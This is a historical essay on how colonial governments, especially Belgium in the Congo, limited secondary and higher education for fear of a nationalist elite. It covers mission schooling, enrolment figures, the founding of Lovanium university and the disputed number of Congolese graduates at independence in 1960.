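# Colonial limits on higher education: the Belgian Congo and comparable cases

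## Why colonial governments feared graduates, and how they limited schooling

European colonial governments in Africa and Asia worried much more about higher education than about primary schooling. Missionaries and village teachers could run primary schools cheaply, and in some colonies these schools reached a large share of children. Several governments offered little or no university-level education, partly because they expected graduates to form a nationalist elite that could organise and lead a movement for independence.

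The best-known case is the Belgian Congo, in central Africa. King Leopold II of Belgium held it as a private domain until 1908, and the Belgian state then governed it until independence in 1960, when it had about thirty university graduates by the usual count. Elsewhere, Britain brought India under direct Crown rule after the rebellion of 1857 and left in 1947. It occupied Egypt in 1882 and took control of the Sudan at the end of the 1890s. The Dutch ruled the Netherlands Indies, now Indonesia, until the Japanese invasion of 1942, and nationalists declared independence in 1945. Portugal kept Angola, Mozambique and its smaller African colonies until the mid-1970s, well after Britain, France and Belgium had left most of the continent.

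### The ruler's dilemma

The historian Ewout Frankema, in *Colonial education and post-colonial governance in the Congo and Indonesia*, describes colonial governments as ambivalent about higher education for their subjects. They needed doctors for health services, engineers and technicians for the mines, plantations and transport networks, and clerks in far larger numbers. Benedict Anderson, in *Imagined Communities*, points out that the empires were too big to staff from Europe, and that a useful clerk had to know both the rulers' language and a local one. By 1928 the Dutch state in the Indies employed almost 250,000 local people, about nine in ten of its employees.

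The same officials feared what these people might do with their schooling. Frankema writes that Dutch politicians in the 1910s and 1920s complained openly of a growing "white-collar proletariat" in the Indies. According to Daniel Tödt's *Belgian colonial rule and lagging elite formation* (2021), Catholic and Liberal politicians in 1920s Belgium felt that the politically active intellectuals of the British and French empires confirmed their fears. They accepted training some Congolese for junior posts as a "necessary evil". In French Indochina, Scott McConnell recounts, Jules Harmand insisted that giving the local population a French education would increase the pressure on French rule.

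Colonial governments could not easily train clerks without risking dissent, because a clerk who could read customs regulations in French could also read political pamphlets. Restricting education to technical subjects did not reliably remove the risk either. Sukarno, who led Indonesia to independence, had trained as an engineer at a Dutch colonial college.

### From the classroom to the nationalist movement

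Were the officials right about graduates? James Coleman's article *Nationalism in Tropical Africa* (1954), which Frankema cites on their fears, argued that Western education was one of several causes of nationalism. Coleman, an American political scientist, was writing while nearly all of tropical Africa was still under colonial rule. Anderson later developed a fuller version of the argument, drawing much of it from Asian evidence. Their combined argument has four steps.

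A colony usually contained many peoples who could not understand one another. Western schooling gave some of them a common language and brought them together in classrooms. In the Indies, Anderson explains, government schools formed a pyramid, with elementary schools in the villages, middle schools in the towns, and colleges only in Batavia (now Jakarta) and Bandung. As pupils advanced, they met others from different villages, then from different language groups, and then from every part of the colony, all of whom had used the same textbooks. People from eastern Sumatra came to see the Ambonese, who lived thousands of miles away and had a different language and religion, as fellow Indonesians, but saw the Malays just across the strait, whose speech they could understand, as foreigners.

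The rulers' language then gave access to the rulers' political ideas, including their ideas about their own freedom. In 1913 the Dutch authorities organised festivities across the Indies for the centenary of Dutch liberation from France, and pressed their Indonesian subjects to take part and contribute money. Suwardi Surjaningrat, a Javanese aristocrat aged 24, responded in a Dutch-language newspaper with an article called "If I were for once to be a Dutchman". He argued that a Dutchman with any sense of decency would not celebrate independence in a country whose people had lost theirs to the Dutch. Suwardi had learned the story of Dutch liberation in a colonial school. Elsewhere, Vietnamese pupils read about the French Revolution, and Congolese children would later read about Belgium's struggle for independence from the Dutch.

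On this argument, graduates' ideas gained political force because their careers were blocked. Coleman observed that nationalist leaders came from the Africans who had gained most from colonialism in income and status, but whom Europeans still refused to treat as equals. They were the people "whom British policy has done most to create and least to satiate". Anderson adds that these careers were confined to a single colony. An African or Burmese official might train in London, but he could rise no higher than a post in Accra or Rangoon, so his colleagues and his grievances all lay inside one colony. French West Africa offers a rough check on this. The William Ponty school near Dakar drew able boys from across the federation, and its former pupils kept a West African comradeship for life. But their jobs were in the separate territories, and they became the leaders of Guinea or Mali. Where a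 graduate could work seems to have influenced which nation he would fight for more than where he had studied.

Lastly, in Coleman's account, the same aggrieved group supplied the organisers of trade unions, cooperatives, farmers' associations and eventually nationalist parties. It had few local rivals for leadership because, as Anderson notes, colonial economies left little room for native large landowners, big merchants or industrialists.

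The argument about what graduates tend to do has clear exceptions, some of them from Coleman. In 1945, Freetown, in Sierra Leone, had more Western-type secondary schools than all the non-British territories of Africa combined. Yet Coleman describes it as a haven of respectability and conservatism, and the less developed hinterland overtook it in the push for self-government. There were also exceptions in Vietnam. *The Origins of the Vietnamese Revolution*, by Hue-Tam Ho Tai, describes two leading reformers of the early 1900s, Phan Bội Châu and Phan Châu Trinh, who were educated in the Chinese classics. Bùi Quang Chiêu had a French degree in agronomic engineering, but he ran a newspaper that supported collaboration with France, and he worried that illiterate war veterans might get the vote.

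So schooling enlarged the pool of possible leaders without determining their politics. Coleman listed four elements in the psychology of colonial nationalism. Education mainly supplied one, an awareness that things could be different. The others were a strong wish for change, a political system that treated self-government as a legitimate aim, and enough freedom to pursue it.

### The means of restriction

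A government that accepted the argument had several places at which to break the chain. The main methods were these:

- Building no universities: before the 1950s the Belgian authorities did not envisage university study for Congolese at all.
- Ending the curriculum early: outside the seminaries, Congolese pupils could go no further than a year or two of secondary school.
- Teaching only in local languages: Congolese children had their first years of school in these, and most never reached the stage at which French began.
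- Barring study abroad: Belgium kept all but a few Congolese out of the metropole, the ruling country itself.
- Closing senior posts: in the 1930s, Ruth First writes, the British were still reducing the African share of senior civil service jobs in West Africa.
- Policing private schools: in 1932 the Dutch required teachers in unrecognised schools in the Indies to register and submit to an official check.

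Several of these restrictions closely match a step in the argument. Teaching in local languages denies students both a common language and access to foreign books. A ban on travel keeps them away from the groups of colonial exiles, workers and ex-soldiers that formed in Paris and London between the wars. Tödt finds no equivalent groups in Belgium.

Closing senior posts to Africans had two opposing effects. It removed a reason to train graduates, since, as Frankema says of the Congo, an administration that would never appoint Africans to high office had little need of Africans with advanced general schooling. But it also gave those who already had that schooling the grievance that officials feared. The policy was therefore safe for the rulers only if very few Africans were qualified for those posts. Coleman thought the Belgians and French understood this, because they matched the output of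 their post-primary schools to the jobs available. British Africa, by contrast, had hundreds of thousands of unemployed or underemployed school-leavers, concentrated in its towns.

A colonial government could also restrict students by opening a university under its own supervision. Paul Beau, the governor-general of French Indochina, founded one in Hanoi in 1906. Japanese colleges were then attracting students from across Asia, and Phan Bội Châu was sending young Vietnamese to them. According to Sara Legrandjacques in *A Colonial University for South-East Asia*, the Hanoi university was meant partly to stop local students from leaving the colony.

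### Intention, delay and disorder

Writers on colonial schooling often treat three separate questions as one: whether a government limited schooling to prevent nationalism, whether the limit delayed independence, and whether it made what followed independence worse. Answering yes to one does not answer the others. The Dutch rule on private schools, for instance, was certainly an attempt at political control, but the protests were so fierce that the government repealed it within months.

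The motives behind these limits are hard to establish from the archives because most limits served more than one purpose. Catholic missions in the Congo wanted as many converts as possible, which favoured many basic schools over a few advanced ones. Basic schools also cost the colonial state very little, and Frankema notes that the state was short of money because its treaty commitment to free trade deprived it of customs revenue. Teaching in local languages also had mixed motives. Senior missionaries and officials, Tödt writes, held the racist belief that Africans had a limited capacity for advanced thought. Many of the missionaries were also Flemish and resented the dominance of French at home. None of these motives requires a fear of graduates, but Tödt still concludes that the Belgians made a "conscious decision" to do without an educated elite, and that fear of anticolonial ideas lay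 behind it. The near-total ban on travel to Belgium supports that reading, since thrift and missionary zeal do little to explain it.

The Hanoi university closed in 1908, after one year of teaching, and did not reopen until 1917. Historians give different accounts of the closure. Tai places it in a year of repression, when the French uncovered a plot to poison the Hanoi garrison, faced peasant protests in central Vietnam, and shut down the Tonkin Free School, a private reformist venture whose leaders had written songs and poems in support of the protesters. Legrandjacques attributes it to "financial issues". Both could be right, but these accounts don't establish the closure as a clear case of shutting a university to stop nationalism.

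Officials' private letters could not settle the questions of delay and disorder. To say that a limit delayed independence is to say that independence would have come sooner without it, and the actual dates cannot confirm that. In a 1954 table, Coleman rated overt nationalism as "Advanced" in Nigeria and "None" in the Belgian Congo. In 1952 more than 4,000 Africans from British territories were studying abroad and nearly 1,000 more were at universities in Africa, compared with a handful from Belgian and Portuguese Africa. Despite these differences, Nigeria and the Congo both became independent in 1960.

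The Belgian limits may not have delayed independence at all. It is also possible that the Congo followed movements elsewhere in Africa, and that with a few thousand graduates of its own it would have pressed for independence years earlier. Comparing it with a similar colony that had no such limit would be the usual way to decide, but the similar colonies differ in too many other ways. Africans in Nigeria had published nearly 100 newspapers and periodicals under British rule, while Coleman knew of no African-owned dailies or weeklies in Belgian Africa. Britain, unlike Belgium, had named self-government as its goal. Plans for independence may even have shaped education policy, rather than the reverse, because a government that expects to hand over power has a reason to educate its successors.

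The same problem affects claims about disorder. Comparing the Congo with Indonesia, Frankema asks whether Congolese schools and public services would still have collapsed under Mobutu, the army officer who ruled from 1965 to 1997, if a significant part of the Congolese elite had reached higher education and senior administrative posts. He answers that it is difficult to know, but that collapse would "surely" have been less likely. That seems reasonable, but "surely" is a strong word for a comparison of two countries when Indonesia had an earlier and stronger nationalist movement and had lived through a Japanese occupation. Statistical tests across many countries enlarge the sample but do not remove the problem. Frankema's counterfactual also changes both education and access to senior posts, so the comparison gives little idea of how the Congo would have fared with a thousand graduates but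 no Africans in those posts.

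## The Belgian Congo, 1908–1954: many primary schools and no university

When Belgium took over the Congo from Leopold II in 1908, about 46,000 Congolese children attended school. By 1957 more than 1.7 million did. Yet for most of that time, Congolese outside the seminaries, which trained priests, could get at most eight years of schooling, including primary school, and the colony had no university until 1954. Catholic missionaries ran most of the schools, and their bargain with the state largely explains why primary education expanded while education beyond it hardly grew.

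### Mission control

The state's partnership with Catholic missions began before Belgian rule. In 1906 Leopold's government signed a treaty with the Holy See under which the missions received land and agreed to provide general, vocational and agricultural education. The Belgian state continued this approach. *Opvoeding en onderwijs in de katholieke missies van Belgisch Kongo (1908-1960)* (Depaepe, Debaere and Van Rompaey, 1991) records that the state put religious orders in charge of the few primary schools it founded after 1908 and gave them three vocational schools that laymen had been running.

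Louis Franck, minister for the colonies from 1918 to 1924, was a Liberal and a freethinker whose party had fought the Church over schooling in Belgium. Yet seven of the eleven members of the commission on Congolese education he appointed in 1922 were clearly Catholic, and four of those directly represented the missions, according to Rozenberg Quarterly's *When Congo Wants To Go To School*. Its leading figure, Edouard De Jonghe, a Leuven professor and a director at the colonial ministry, argued that a state network would be very expensive, would lack continuity and would not reach most Congolese. Missionaries drew little pay, had no families to support, stayed for life and already knew the local languages. Depaepe and colleagues think the missions' savings in money and organisation probably decided the matter.

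The ministry published the resulting plan in 1925 as the *Projet d'organisation de l'enseignement libre*, a scheme for subsidised private schools. The missions signed agreements based on it in 1926, and the final curriculum appeared in 1929 in a booklet that missionaries and colonists called the *Brochure Jaune* (yellow brochure). The agreements promised twenty years of grants-in-aid, meaning state money for privately run schools that accept inspection. According to Depaepe and colleagues, subsidies rose about seventeenfold, from 220,500 francs in 1924 to 3,843,508 in 1926.

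Only "national" missions could receive the money. To qualify, a mission needed its headquarters in Belgium, Belgian leaders and a majority of Belgian members. These rules excluded nearly all the Protestant missionaries, who came mainly from Britain and the United States. In 1908, Protestants taught about 27,000 of the colony's 46,000 pupils. They received nothing until the government changed the rules after the Second World War. De Jonghe defended their exclusion on grounds of sovereignty, writing that Belgium and its missionaries were too weak to compete with the combined forces of foreign educators.

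The Catholic missions gave up little in return. They resisted state inspection for years, and the final scheme left inspection largely in their hands. A missionary inspected the mission schools and reported to the state inspectorate, which after 1933 consisted of a chief, a deputy and three regional inspectors for the whole colony. Officials who opposed the missions usually had to back down. In 1937 the governor-general, Pierre Ryckmans, a devout Catholic, offered money for Protestant schools in areas with many Protestant families. The bishops appealed to the minister and the king, and according to Rozenberg Quarterly, Ryckmans had to withdraw the funding and justify himself before both the king and the pope. As late as January 1955, the bishops threatened to close every Catholic school in the Congo over budget cuts, and the minister, an anticlerical Liberal named Auguste Buisseret, gave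 way within eleven days.

### Eight years of school

The 1925 plan had three tiers. The first lasted two years and was the only schooling most rural children received. A Congolese teacher, supervised by a travelling missionary, taught religion, hygiene, and basic reading, writing and arithmetic. The school day lasted four or five hours, including at least one of manual labour, usually farming. According to the yellow brochure, the teacher needed hardly any literary training if he took his vocation seriously.

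A small minority went on to three more years of school, offered only in towns and at central mission stations. These schools added history, geography and French, which was compulsory in the towns and optional elsewhere. Each school also had to keep a farm and a workshop, because most pupils would return to their home villages as skilled workers.

The last tier consisted of "special schools", also lasting three years, which prepared pupils for jobs the colony could not find enough Europeans to fill. Boys trained as clerks, primary teachers or craftsmen, with courses in trades such as carpentry, metalwork and plumbing. The clerks' schools gave the most general education, mainly French and arithmetic, and also taught a European style of living so that pupils would get on with white employers and colleagues. Girls who reached this tier learned housekeeping and some farming.

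Schooling ended after eight years, roughly a full primary education plus the first year or two of secondary school. Frankema puts the limit for even the brightest Congolese at this point. A certificate from a special school led to a job but not to further study, apart from a few places on courses for medical assistants.

Most teaching took place in one of four regional languages: Kikongo, Lingala, Swahili and Tshiluba. This was a compromise, since the Congo had about 220 languages. The planners believed that teaching in a European language broke every principle of educational theory. The missionaries De Jonghe met on his 1924–25 tour of the schools also urged him not to make subsidies depend on French. A child who left after two years could therefore read, at best, a regional language. The schools did little to give the colony's peoples a common language, which Anderson argues a national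 movement needs.

Officials did not necessarily choose the languages for that reason. In 1931 the inspector-general for education suggested making French a condition of subsidy, with lessons in French from the third year. He wanted to get rid of requests from Protestant missions, whose staff he thought would never learn the language. Since he was willing to spread French among Congolese pupils for this purpose, he was evidently not very worried about what they might read.

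Later revisions lengthened the course. A draft curriculum of 1938 would have raised the maximum from eight years to ten and created four-year middle schools for future office juniors. The planners wanted these pupils to wear European clothes and eat with a knife and fork. Disagreement with the missions, and then the war, kept the draft from coming into force. The curriculum of 1948 introduced six-year secondary schools on the Belgian model, partly to prepare an elite for university once circumstances allowed one to open. But pupils were selected for the stream leading to these schools after only two years of primary school. Missionary inspectors first judged which pupils were suitable, and an entrance examination followed. Rozenberg Quarterly describes the choice as almost entirely irreversible. A boy who began the new secondary course in 1948 would have finished in 1954.

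### How many pupils, and how far they went

Frankema's figures show how fast the schools grew.

| Year | Pupils enrolled | Foreign missionaries |
|---|---|---|
| 1908 | 46,000 | 500 |
| 1929 | 350,000 | 2,500 |
| 1938 | 562,851 | 3,732 |
| 1950 | 970,372 | 5,336 |
| 1957 | 1,718,931 | 7,205 |

Enrolment grew 37-fold while the number of missionaries grew about 14-fold. Congolese teachers made up the difference, which is why the missions put so much of their post-primary effort into training them. According to Tödt, between 54 and 74 percent of post-primary pupils were in teacher training.

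The share of children in school is harder to establish, because nobody knew how many children there were. Frankema estimated the number by projecting post-war population figures backwards at an assumed growth rate. He puts enrolment just before the Second World War at over 20 percent of children aged 5 to 14, compared with an average of 18.2 percent in British Africa and little more than 5 percent in French and Portuguese Africa. Depaepe and colleagues give a figure of about 58 percent for 1960, when the neighbouring French colonies ranged from 4 to 34 percent. Girls made up only about an eighth of enrolment in the subsidised schools in 1926 and no more than a fifth of all pupils in 1960.

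Some of these schools provided very little education. During the war the colonial minister published a brochure boasting of more than a million pupils in the Congo. Van Riel, a member of the official commission for the protection of the natives, replied that Europeans understood "primary school" to mean something entirely different from what existed in the bush, where many schools taught only the rudiments. A 1962 census, which found that 31.3 percent of people over 15 could read and write, partly supports his account.

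Few pupils went beyond primary school. Tödt gives 1,256 pupils in post-primary schools in 1929 and 3,630 in 1943. Frankema estimates that secondary enrolment in 1960 equalled about 1 percent of the population aged 12 to 17. The figure of about 4 percent in some accounts is the share of all Congolese pupils who were in secondary school, which Depaepe and colleagues put at 4.1 percent in 1961, against 9.6 percent for Africa as a whole. The share in higher education was 0.1 percent in the Congo and 0.4 percent across Africa.

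By African standards, though, secondary schooling in the Congo was not exceptionally rare. EHNE, an online encyclopaedia of European history, ranks the Congo sixth in Africa for elementary enrolment in 1960 and twelfth for secondary. Its secondary share looks so small partly because its primary enrolment was so large. Many African colonies sent very few children to secondary school, but the Congo was more unusual in having such a large primary system and almost nothing at university level.

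### Medical and agricultural assistants

In at least two fields, the colony needed people with more than eight years of schooling. In 1925 the Jesuits and the Catholic University of Leuven set up a medical foundation at Kisantu, in the west of the colony, to do research and train Congolese. It began with a school for nurses, whose pupils learned mainly the principles of hygiene. In 1936 it added a course for "native medical assistants".

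As Depaepe and colleagues explain, there were no secondary-school leavers for the school to recruit, so the foundation took qualified primary teachers. Those who wanted to become medical assistants first had to take a two-year preparatory course. From 1939 the foundation ran its own secondary classes.

A sister institution for agriculture opened at Kisantu in 1932. It admitted boys straight from the upper primary schools for six years of training, five of theory and one of practical work. Its graduates promoted new crops and farming methods, which was difficult because many young men preferred to look for better-paid work in town.

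These men were the most highly trained Congolese outside the Church, but the courses trained them as assistants to European doctors and agronomists and did not lead to a degree. The government was partly responsible for the shortage of qualified candidates. By the mid-1930s Leuven had found teachers, money and willing students for advanced training, but the colony still lacked an ordinary secondary school, which the state and the missions could have provided much sooner than they did.

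### Barriers outside the classroom

With few exceptions, Congolese could not enter Belgium. When Stéphane Kaoze, the first Congolese Catholic priest, toured the country with his bishop in 1920, he caused a sensation. Ambitious students elsewhere got round the limits of colonial schools by studying in the metropole, but the restriction closed that route to most Congolese. Depaepe (2011), in *Ejes de la política educativa colonial en el Congo Belga (1908-1960)*, points out that mass primary schooling naturally created a desire for more education, and that the authorities did not want Congolese to go to Belgium in large numbers to get it.

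The ban was part of a wider effort to keep politics out of the colony. Belgium used its Congolese soldiers only in Africa during the First World War, so few men came home with experience of Europe. It barred Belgian Communist Party representatives from travelling to the Congo, and the party's attempts to send propaganda from Antwerp with Congolese sailors failed. Even Belgian citizens could not vote while they lived in the colony.

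Senior posts were closed to educated Congolese who stayed in the Congo. The army promoted no African above sergeant-major. In the civil administration, Belgium could do without African officials because it sent so many of its own. Frankema cites a sample of 33 African colonies in the late 1930s in which the Congo had 728 European administrators and the average colony had 94. Nigeria, with more than twice the Congo's population, had 353.

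The missions also kept influence over their pupils after they left school. From the late 1920s, religious orders in Léopoldville ran associations for former pupils, with periodicals that showed couples married in the approved way, in suits and white wedding dresses. The orders also organised study circles and sports clubs and, in 1933, started *La Croix du Congo*, a newspaper with an all-Congolese editorial staff under missionary patronage. Évolués, as Belgians called Africans with Western schooling and clerical or skilled jobs, thus had some social life and a press, but they did not control either.

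Religion offered another way to organise. Kimbanguism, a movement that drew on Christian teaching, formed around the Congolese preacher Simon Kimbangu in 1921. The administration considered it dangerous and brutally suppressed it, driving it underground. In districts where the movement was popular, according to Frankema, officials then opened state schools that banned religious instruction. Some officials came to suspect the Catholic missions too, because they thought the missions encouraged independent thinking by detaching people from their traditional values. De Jonghe saw a particular risk in Protestant teaching, partly because it relied on the Old Testament, in which the prophets denounce the oppressors of the chosen people.

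In *Ideology in the Schoolbooks in the Belgian Congo*, Vinck (1995) analysed about fifty elementary textbooks from the north and west of the colony and found that they gave an important place to the legitimacy of colonisation and the sources of colonial authority.

### The evidence on motives

Officials chose these limits deliberately, and this is well documented. The 1929 curriculum fixed the number of years of schooling and the jobs it led to. The 1948 rules set quotas for entry to the selective classes and required provincial inspectors, supervised by the provincial governor, to check examination results against the quotas. What officials were trying to achieve is harder to establish.

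People often explain the lack of a university with the slogan "pas d'élites, pas d'ennuis" ("no elites, no trouble"), sometimes citing the Belgian historian Jean Stengers. The slogan sums up one reading of the policy, but people usually quote it without giving a speaker, date or document. Unless someone can supply these, it is better evidence of how people remembered Belgian rule than of what a minister decided.

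In a 1930 book, Franck wrote that the aim was not to create "an imitation of Europeans, a black Belgian", but a better Congolese, healthy, hard-working and aware of his obligations to authority. He was openly saying that the schools should produce obedient workers and that Congolese should not receive a Belgian education. The passage doesn't mention independence, so it leaves unclear whether he feared nationalism or simply thought European schooling unsuitable for Africans, which was a fashionable view. The Phelps Stokes Fund, an American foundation, had also warned against transferring European and American schooling wholesale, and Franck's commission used the Fund's 1922 report on African education.

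Racist beliefs about ability are at least as well documented. After his tour, De Jonghe wrote that "the black is not able to produce continuous effort". In a 1936 report that the ministry used to justify its new draft curriculum, Brother Melage called the existing lessons too hard for the Congolese and described the African as a born imitator incapable of abstract thought. He accepted that the few who became priests or teachers showed that study was possible. Such beliefs help explain why so few Belgians thought a university worth building. They explain the quotas and the travel ban less well, because officials who expected candidates to fail would have had little reason to limit how many could try.

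Saving money was another declared motive. Jules Renkin, the first Belgian minister for the colonies, let slip that education in the Congo should cost as little as possible, and the government largely followed this policy. Parliament had accepted the colony in 1908 on the understanding that it would not burden the Belgian treasury. School subsidies averaged about 1.6 percent of the colonial budget between 1912 and 1925 and almost 3 percent from then until the war. Before 1940 the state spent less than ten American cents per inhabitant a year on education, a small fraction of what the Dutch spent in the Indies.

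But saving money was also a reason to train Africans. In 1916 Renkin told the governor-general that if committed and skilled black employees could replace the white staff, the financial, political and economic progress would be incredible. A government that wanted above all to save money would have followed his advice and trained Congolese to do some of the work of its 728 administrators. Low budgets therefore explain the meager village schools much better than they explain the ceiling on Congolese education.

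The missions' first concern was conversion. Their second, judging by their meetings and letters, was to keep out the state and other teachers. De Jonghe objected when he found local officials in the east funding secular village schools from native court receipts, saying the schools would cause conflict with the missionaries. Mission leaders also disliked too much schooling in itself. Around 1919 the heads of the missions in the Congo warned the government that uprooting people from the soil and manual labour would ruin the colony. Florent Mortier, who chaired the mission superiors in Belgium, still strongly opposed higher education in the 1930s and accepted it only later. Yet the missions could run advanced courses when they wanted priests, as their years-long seminary courses in Latin and philosophy showed.

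Whether fear of graduates was among the motives depends on the kind of fear. Many documents show anxiety about educated people who would be discontented or out of place. The yellow brochure foresaw a surplus of young men who would finish the upper primary classes and find no place in further study, and it proposed instilling habits of regular work as a remedy. Albert Maus, a missionary who reviewed the 1938 draft, wanted strict selection as early as possible to limit resentment among the pupils turned away. He wrote that a pupil with two or three years of school would be hard to stop and one with five harder still, but that someone who learned early enough that he could go no further would leave "a little discontent, but not bitter".

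The link from there to independence rests more on historians' accounts than on the officials' own words. Tödt, drawing partly on Stengers, writes that Belgian politicians of the 1920s feared an educated elite might take up pan-Africanism and communism. Depaepe and colleagues write that the authorities hoped to avoid an embittered and uprooted class of intellectuals, which they call the breeding ground of movements for independence. These historians know the archives well, and the travel ban and the treatment of Kimbanguism fit their judgements, but they are still summarizing what officials thought. *Maintenir une hiérarchie des races* (Leloup 2015) examines a related question, the reasons for the army's colour bar. Leloup found no trace in the colonial ministry's archives of anyone weighing the danger of a black officer class, so he offers that fear only as a hypothesis.

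The evidence therefore shows that Belgian officials feared political ideas from abroad, and that both they and the missionaries feared a discontented educated class. The claim that they held back secondary and higher education mainly to prevent an independence movement is an inference. It is reasonable, and probably right about some of the politicians, but it is less convincing about the missionaries, who had run the schools this way since before there was any nationalism to fear.

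Belgians usually defended the policy as gradualism, which meant giving the whole population primary schooling before building secondary schools and universities. They believed in the principle enough to fill hundreds of thousands of school places. An early version of the curriculum said that education must reach the great majority of children, and De Jonghe used the same argument against a state network. But gradualism is compatible with the political explanation. Depaepe and colleagues say that one of its purposes was to avoid creating an embittered intellectual class, and delaying higher education for a generation or more suited anyone who feared its consequences.

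It also assumed that Belgium would have plenty of time. According to *Centrifugal forces of decolonization (1957–1960)*, the architects of colonial policy at the end of the Second World War expected to decolonise in 1985, a hundred years after the founding of Leopold's Congo Free State. On that timetable, a university that opened in 1954 would have had three decades to train doctors, lawyers and administrators before independence, but it had less than six years.

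## How many Congolese graduates there were in 1960

Published counts of Congolese with a university degree at independence range from 8 to 31, in a population of about 13 million. The counts differ because some writers included people that others left out. Even the highest count is tiny, mainly because the colony's first university, Lovanium, opened near Léopoldville only in October 1954 and awarded its first degrees in 1958.

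### Opposition to Lovanium

The Catholic University of Leuven pressed for a university in the Congo long before the government wanted one. The most persistent advocate was Guy Malengreau, a Leuven law professor whose father had helped found the medical school at Kisantu. According to *De klacht van Nkunda* (Mantels 2010), Malengreau predicted in the late 1940s that the colony would end in chaos unless Belgium worked for the political emancipation of the Congolese and educated an elite among them. Few Belgians felt the same urgency. In January 1959 a forecast in a Flemish scientific journal still put independence around the year 2000.

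In 1947 Leuven merged the medical and agricultural schools at Kisantu with a new school of administration, which Malengreau had planned to prepare Congolese for government work. The merged institution was called the Centre Universitaire Congolais Lovanium, although Hiraux (2008), in *Médecins à Lovanium*, puts its teaching at the level of a higher technical college. Six-year secondary schools had been introduced in 1948, and their first leavers would need either places in Europe or a university in the Congo. Leuven wanted to build the university, and in 1950 the government signed an agreement to pay for one.

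Officials then tried to limit what it could teach. Léo Pétillon, the governor-general, wanted technical faculties but no faculty of law or of philosophy and literature. *Émergence et développement des universités privées à Kinshasa* (Pidika Mukawa, 2013) cites an account in which he argued that the Congo needed agronomists, engineers and teachers, not philosophers. The colonial minister, André Dequae, agreed. When he authorised university teaching in July 1953, he excluded law, philosophy and literature because, according to *Orígenes de la educación superior y universitaria* (Jurado Cepas, 2014), the authorities still considered them dangerous.

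This exclusion is better evidence of political fear than the long absence of any university is. Thrift cannot explain it, because a law faculty needs little more than lecturers and books, and the ministry approved a medical faculty, which needed a large hospital. Pétillon's argument about priorities is a reasonable case for opening the technical faculties first and giving them most of the places, but it is hardly a reason to stop a handful of students from studying law.

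The Church was divided too. The Jesuits, who ran the Kisantu centre, treated the university as an extension of their seminaries, while Leuven's lay professors wanted to train a Congolese elite for positions in a Western-style society. The Belgian bishops sided with Leuven and, in July 1954, replaced the Jesuit rector with Luc Gillon, a priest and nuclear scientist from the Leuven staff.

By then the project had a more powerful opponent in Buisseret, the anticlerical minister for the colonies, who wanted a state university in place of the Catholic one. He belonged to the coalition of Socialists and Liberals that Belgium had elected in April. About thirty students had started a preparatory year in January, and Hiraux explains that their results would decide whether the state allowed and subsidised university courses at all. Eleven of them passed the entrance examination in August, and Lovanium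 opened on 12 October.

Seven Congolese passed their first-year university examinations in June 1955, according to Rozenberg Quarterly. Many colonists had still been claiming that Congolese were incapable of university study, and Mantels thinks the examinations ended that argument.

Buisseret also got his state university, but it did not replace Lovanium. It opened in 1956 at Elisabethville (now Lubumbashi), in the mining region of the south-east, and attracted far fewer African students than Lovanium. Party rivalry in Belgium contributed a good deal to the founding of both universities. The historian Idesbald Goddeeris told Veto, the Leuven student newspaper, that Lovanium was partly a way for Leuven to take a position in the "School War", the conflict between Catholics and secular parties over Belgian education. The colonial state supplied about 80 percent of Lovanium's money.

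### Who the students were

Hiraux reproduces the enrolment figures that Lovanium published for its tenth anniversary.

| Academic year | Congolese | Other Africans | Non-Africans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1954–55 | 26 | 4 | 3 | 33 |
| 1955–56 | 70 | 7 | 10 | 87 |
| 1956–57 | 99 | 23 | 47 | 169 |
| 1957–58 | 142 | 35 | 72 | 249 |
| 1958–59 | 191 | 57 | 117 | 365 |
| 1959–60 | 264 | 81 | 140 | 485 |

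Accounts of the first year differ. EHNE also gives a total of 33 students, but only 11 Congolese. That figure is probably a confusion with the 11 who passed the entrance examination. A notice from the time of the opening, *La Première Université Congolaise*, lists about 20 students, 17 Congolese and three European, and reports that 11 of the 17 had passed the pre-university examination.

The notice fits the university's own figures quite well. Twelve of the university's 33 students were still in a preparatory class, which leaves 21 on degree courses, one more than in the notice. The numbers in each subject are almost identical in the two sources. So about seventeen Congolese began degrees in 1954, and the other nine or so on the roll were probably still preparing for one.

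Congolese were the majority at Lovanium every year before independence, although their share fell from about four-fifths to just over half as more Europeans enrolled. The mistaken figure of 11 Congolese among 33 students matters because it implies that the university was mainly for settlers' children, for whom EHNE says university places were reserved.

Most university students in the colony as a whole may still have been European. Lovanium had 345 African students and 140 Europeans in 1959–60, so Europeans at Elisabethville would have had to outnumber Africans there by more than 205. Elisabethville was European enough to make that plausible, but only its enrolment figures could show whether it was so.

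Even at Lovanium, almost a third of the students (152 of 485) were in preparatory classes in 1959–60, a long way from a degree. EHNE notes that Congolese girls still had no access to higher education.

### From eight to thirty-one

The lowest figure comes from Laurent Nkunda, a rebel leader in eastern Congo, who complained to an interviewer in about 2008 that 75 years of colonialism had produced eight graduates. Mantels started from this complaint and collected the rival figures. Valentin Mudimbe, a philosopher and himself an early Congolese graduate, counted nine: seven in social and economic sciences, one psychologist and one agricultural engineer. Paule Bouvier, a Brussels sociologist, gave 15 in 1965 and later raised it to 29. The historian Jean Stengers gave 16, which David Van Reybrouck repeated in his 2010 history of the Congo. John Hargreaves gave 31.

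Mantels then went back to the diplomas. Lovanium awarded 26 in 1958 and 1959, 16 of them to non-Europeans. Most of the 16 were Congolese, but an unknown number came from other African countries, so Lovanium had produced at most 16 Congolese graduates by 30 June 1960.

Nearly all sixteen were probably Congolese. Most people who graduated in 1958 or 1959 must have started in 1954 or 1955, when Lovanium had 96 Congolese enrolments and only 11 from the rest of Africa. If both groups graduated at the same rate, one or two of the sixteen diplomas went to other Africans. That estimate gives Lovanium alone about fourteen Congolese graduates, which would make the counts of eight and nine too low.

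The best-known figure, sixteen, matches Mantels's total for Lovanium's non-European graduates. This may be a coincidence. If the figure comes from that total, it includes a few people who were not Congolese and leaves out all Congolese who graduated elsewhere.

Those other graduates are much harder to trace. A few Congolese reached Belgian universities in the 1950s with the help of missions or private patrons. Among them were Thomas Kanza, who studied at Leuven, and Justin Bomboko, a later foreign minister, who studied at the Free University of Brussels. The four Belgian universities together had 11 such students in 1957, 22 in 1958 and 27 in 1959, but Mantels found no figures for how many graduated. He found no published figures for Elisabethville's graduates either, though its first class, in 1960, included at most four Congolese.

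From this he concludes that the true number was perhaps around thirty. Jurado Cepas, relying on a 1972 study of Lovanium by Bernadette Lacroix, also gives 30 for 1960. The estimate is sensible, but the records don't quite add up to it. Lovanium accounts for sixteen graduates at most, so about fourteen people would have needed degrees from Belgium or elsewhere. That is a lot, given that Belgian universities had only 11 Congolese students three years before independence. The date of the count could explain much of the difference, because Lovanium's class of 1960 graduated about a month after independence on 30 June and would be included only in a count that ran to the end of the year.

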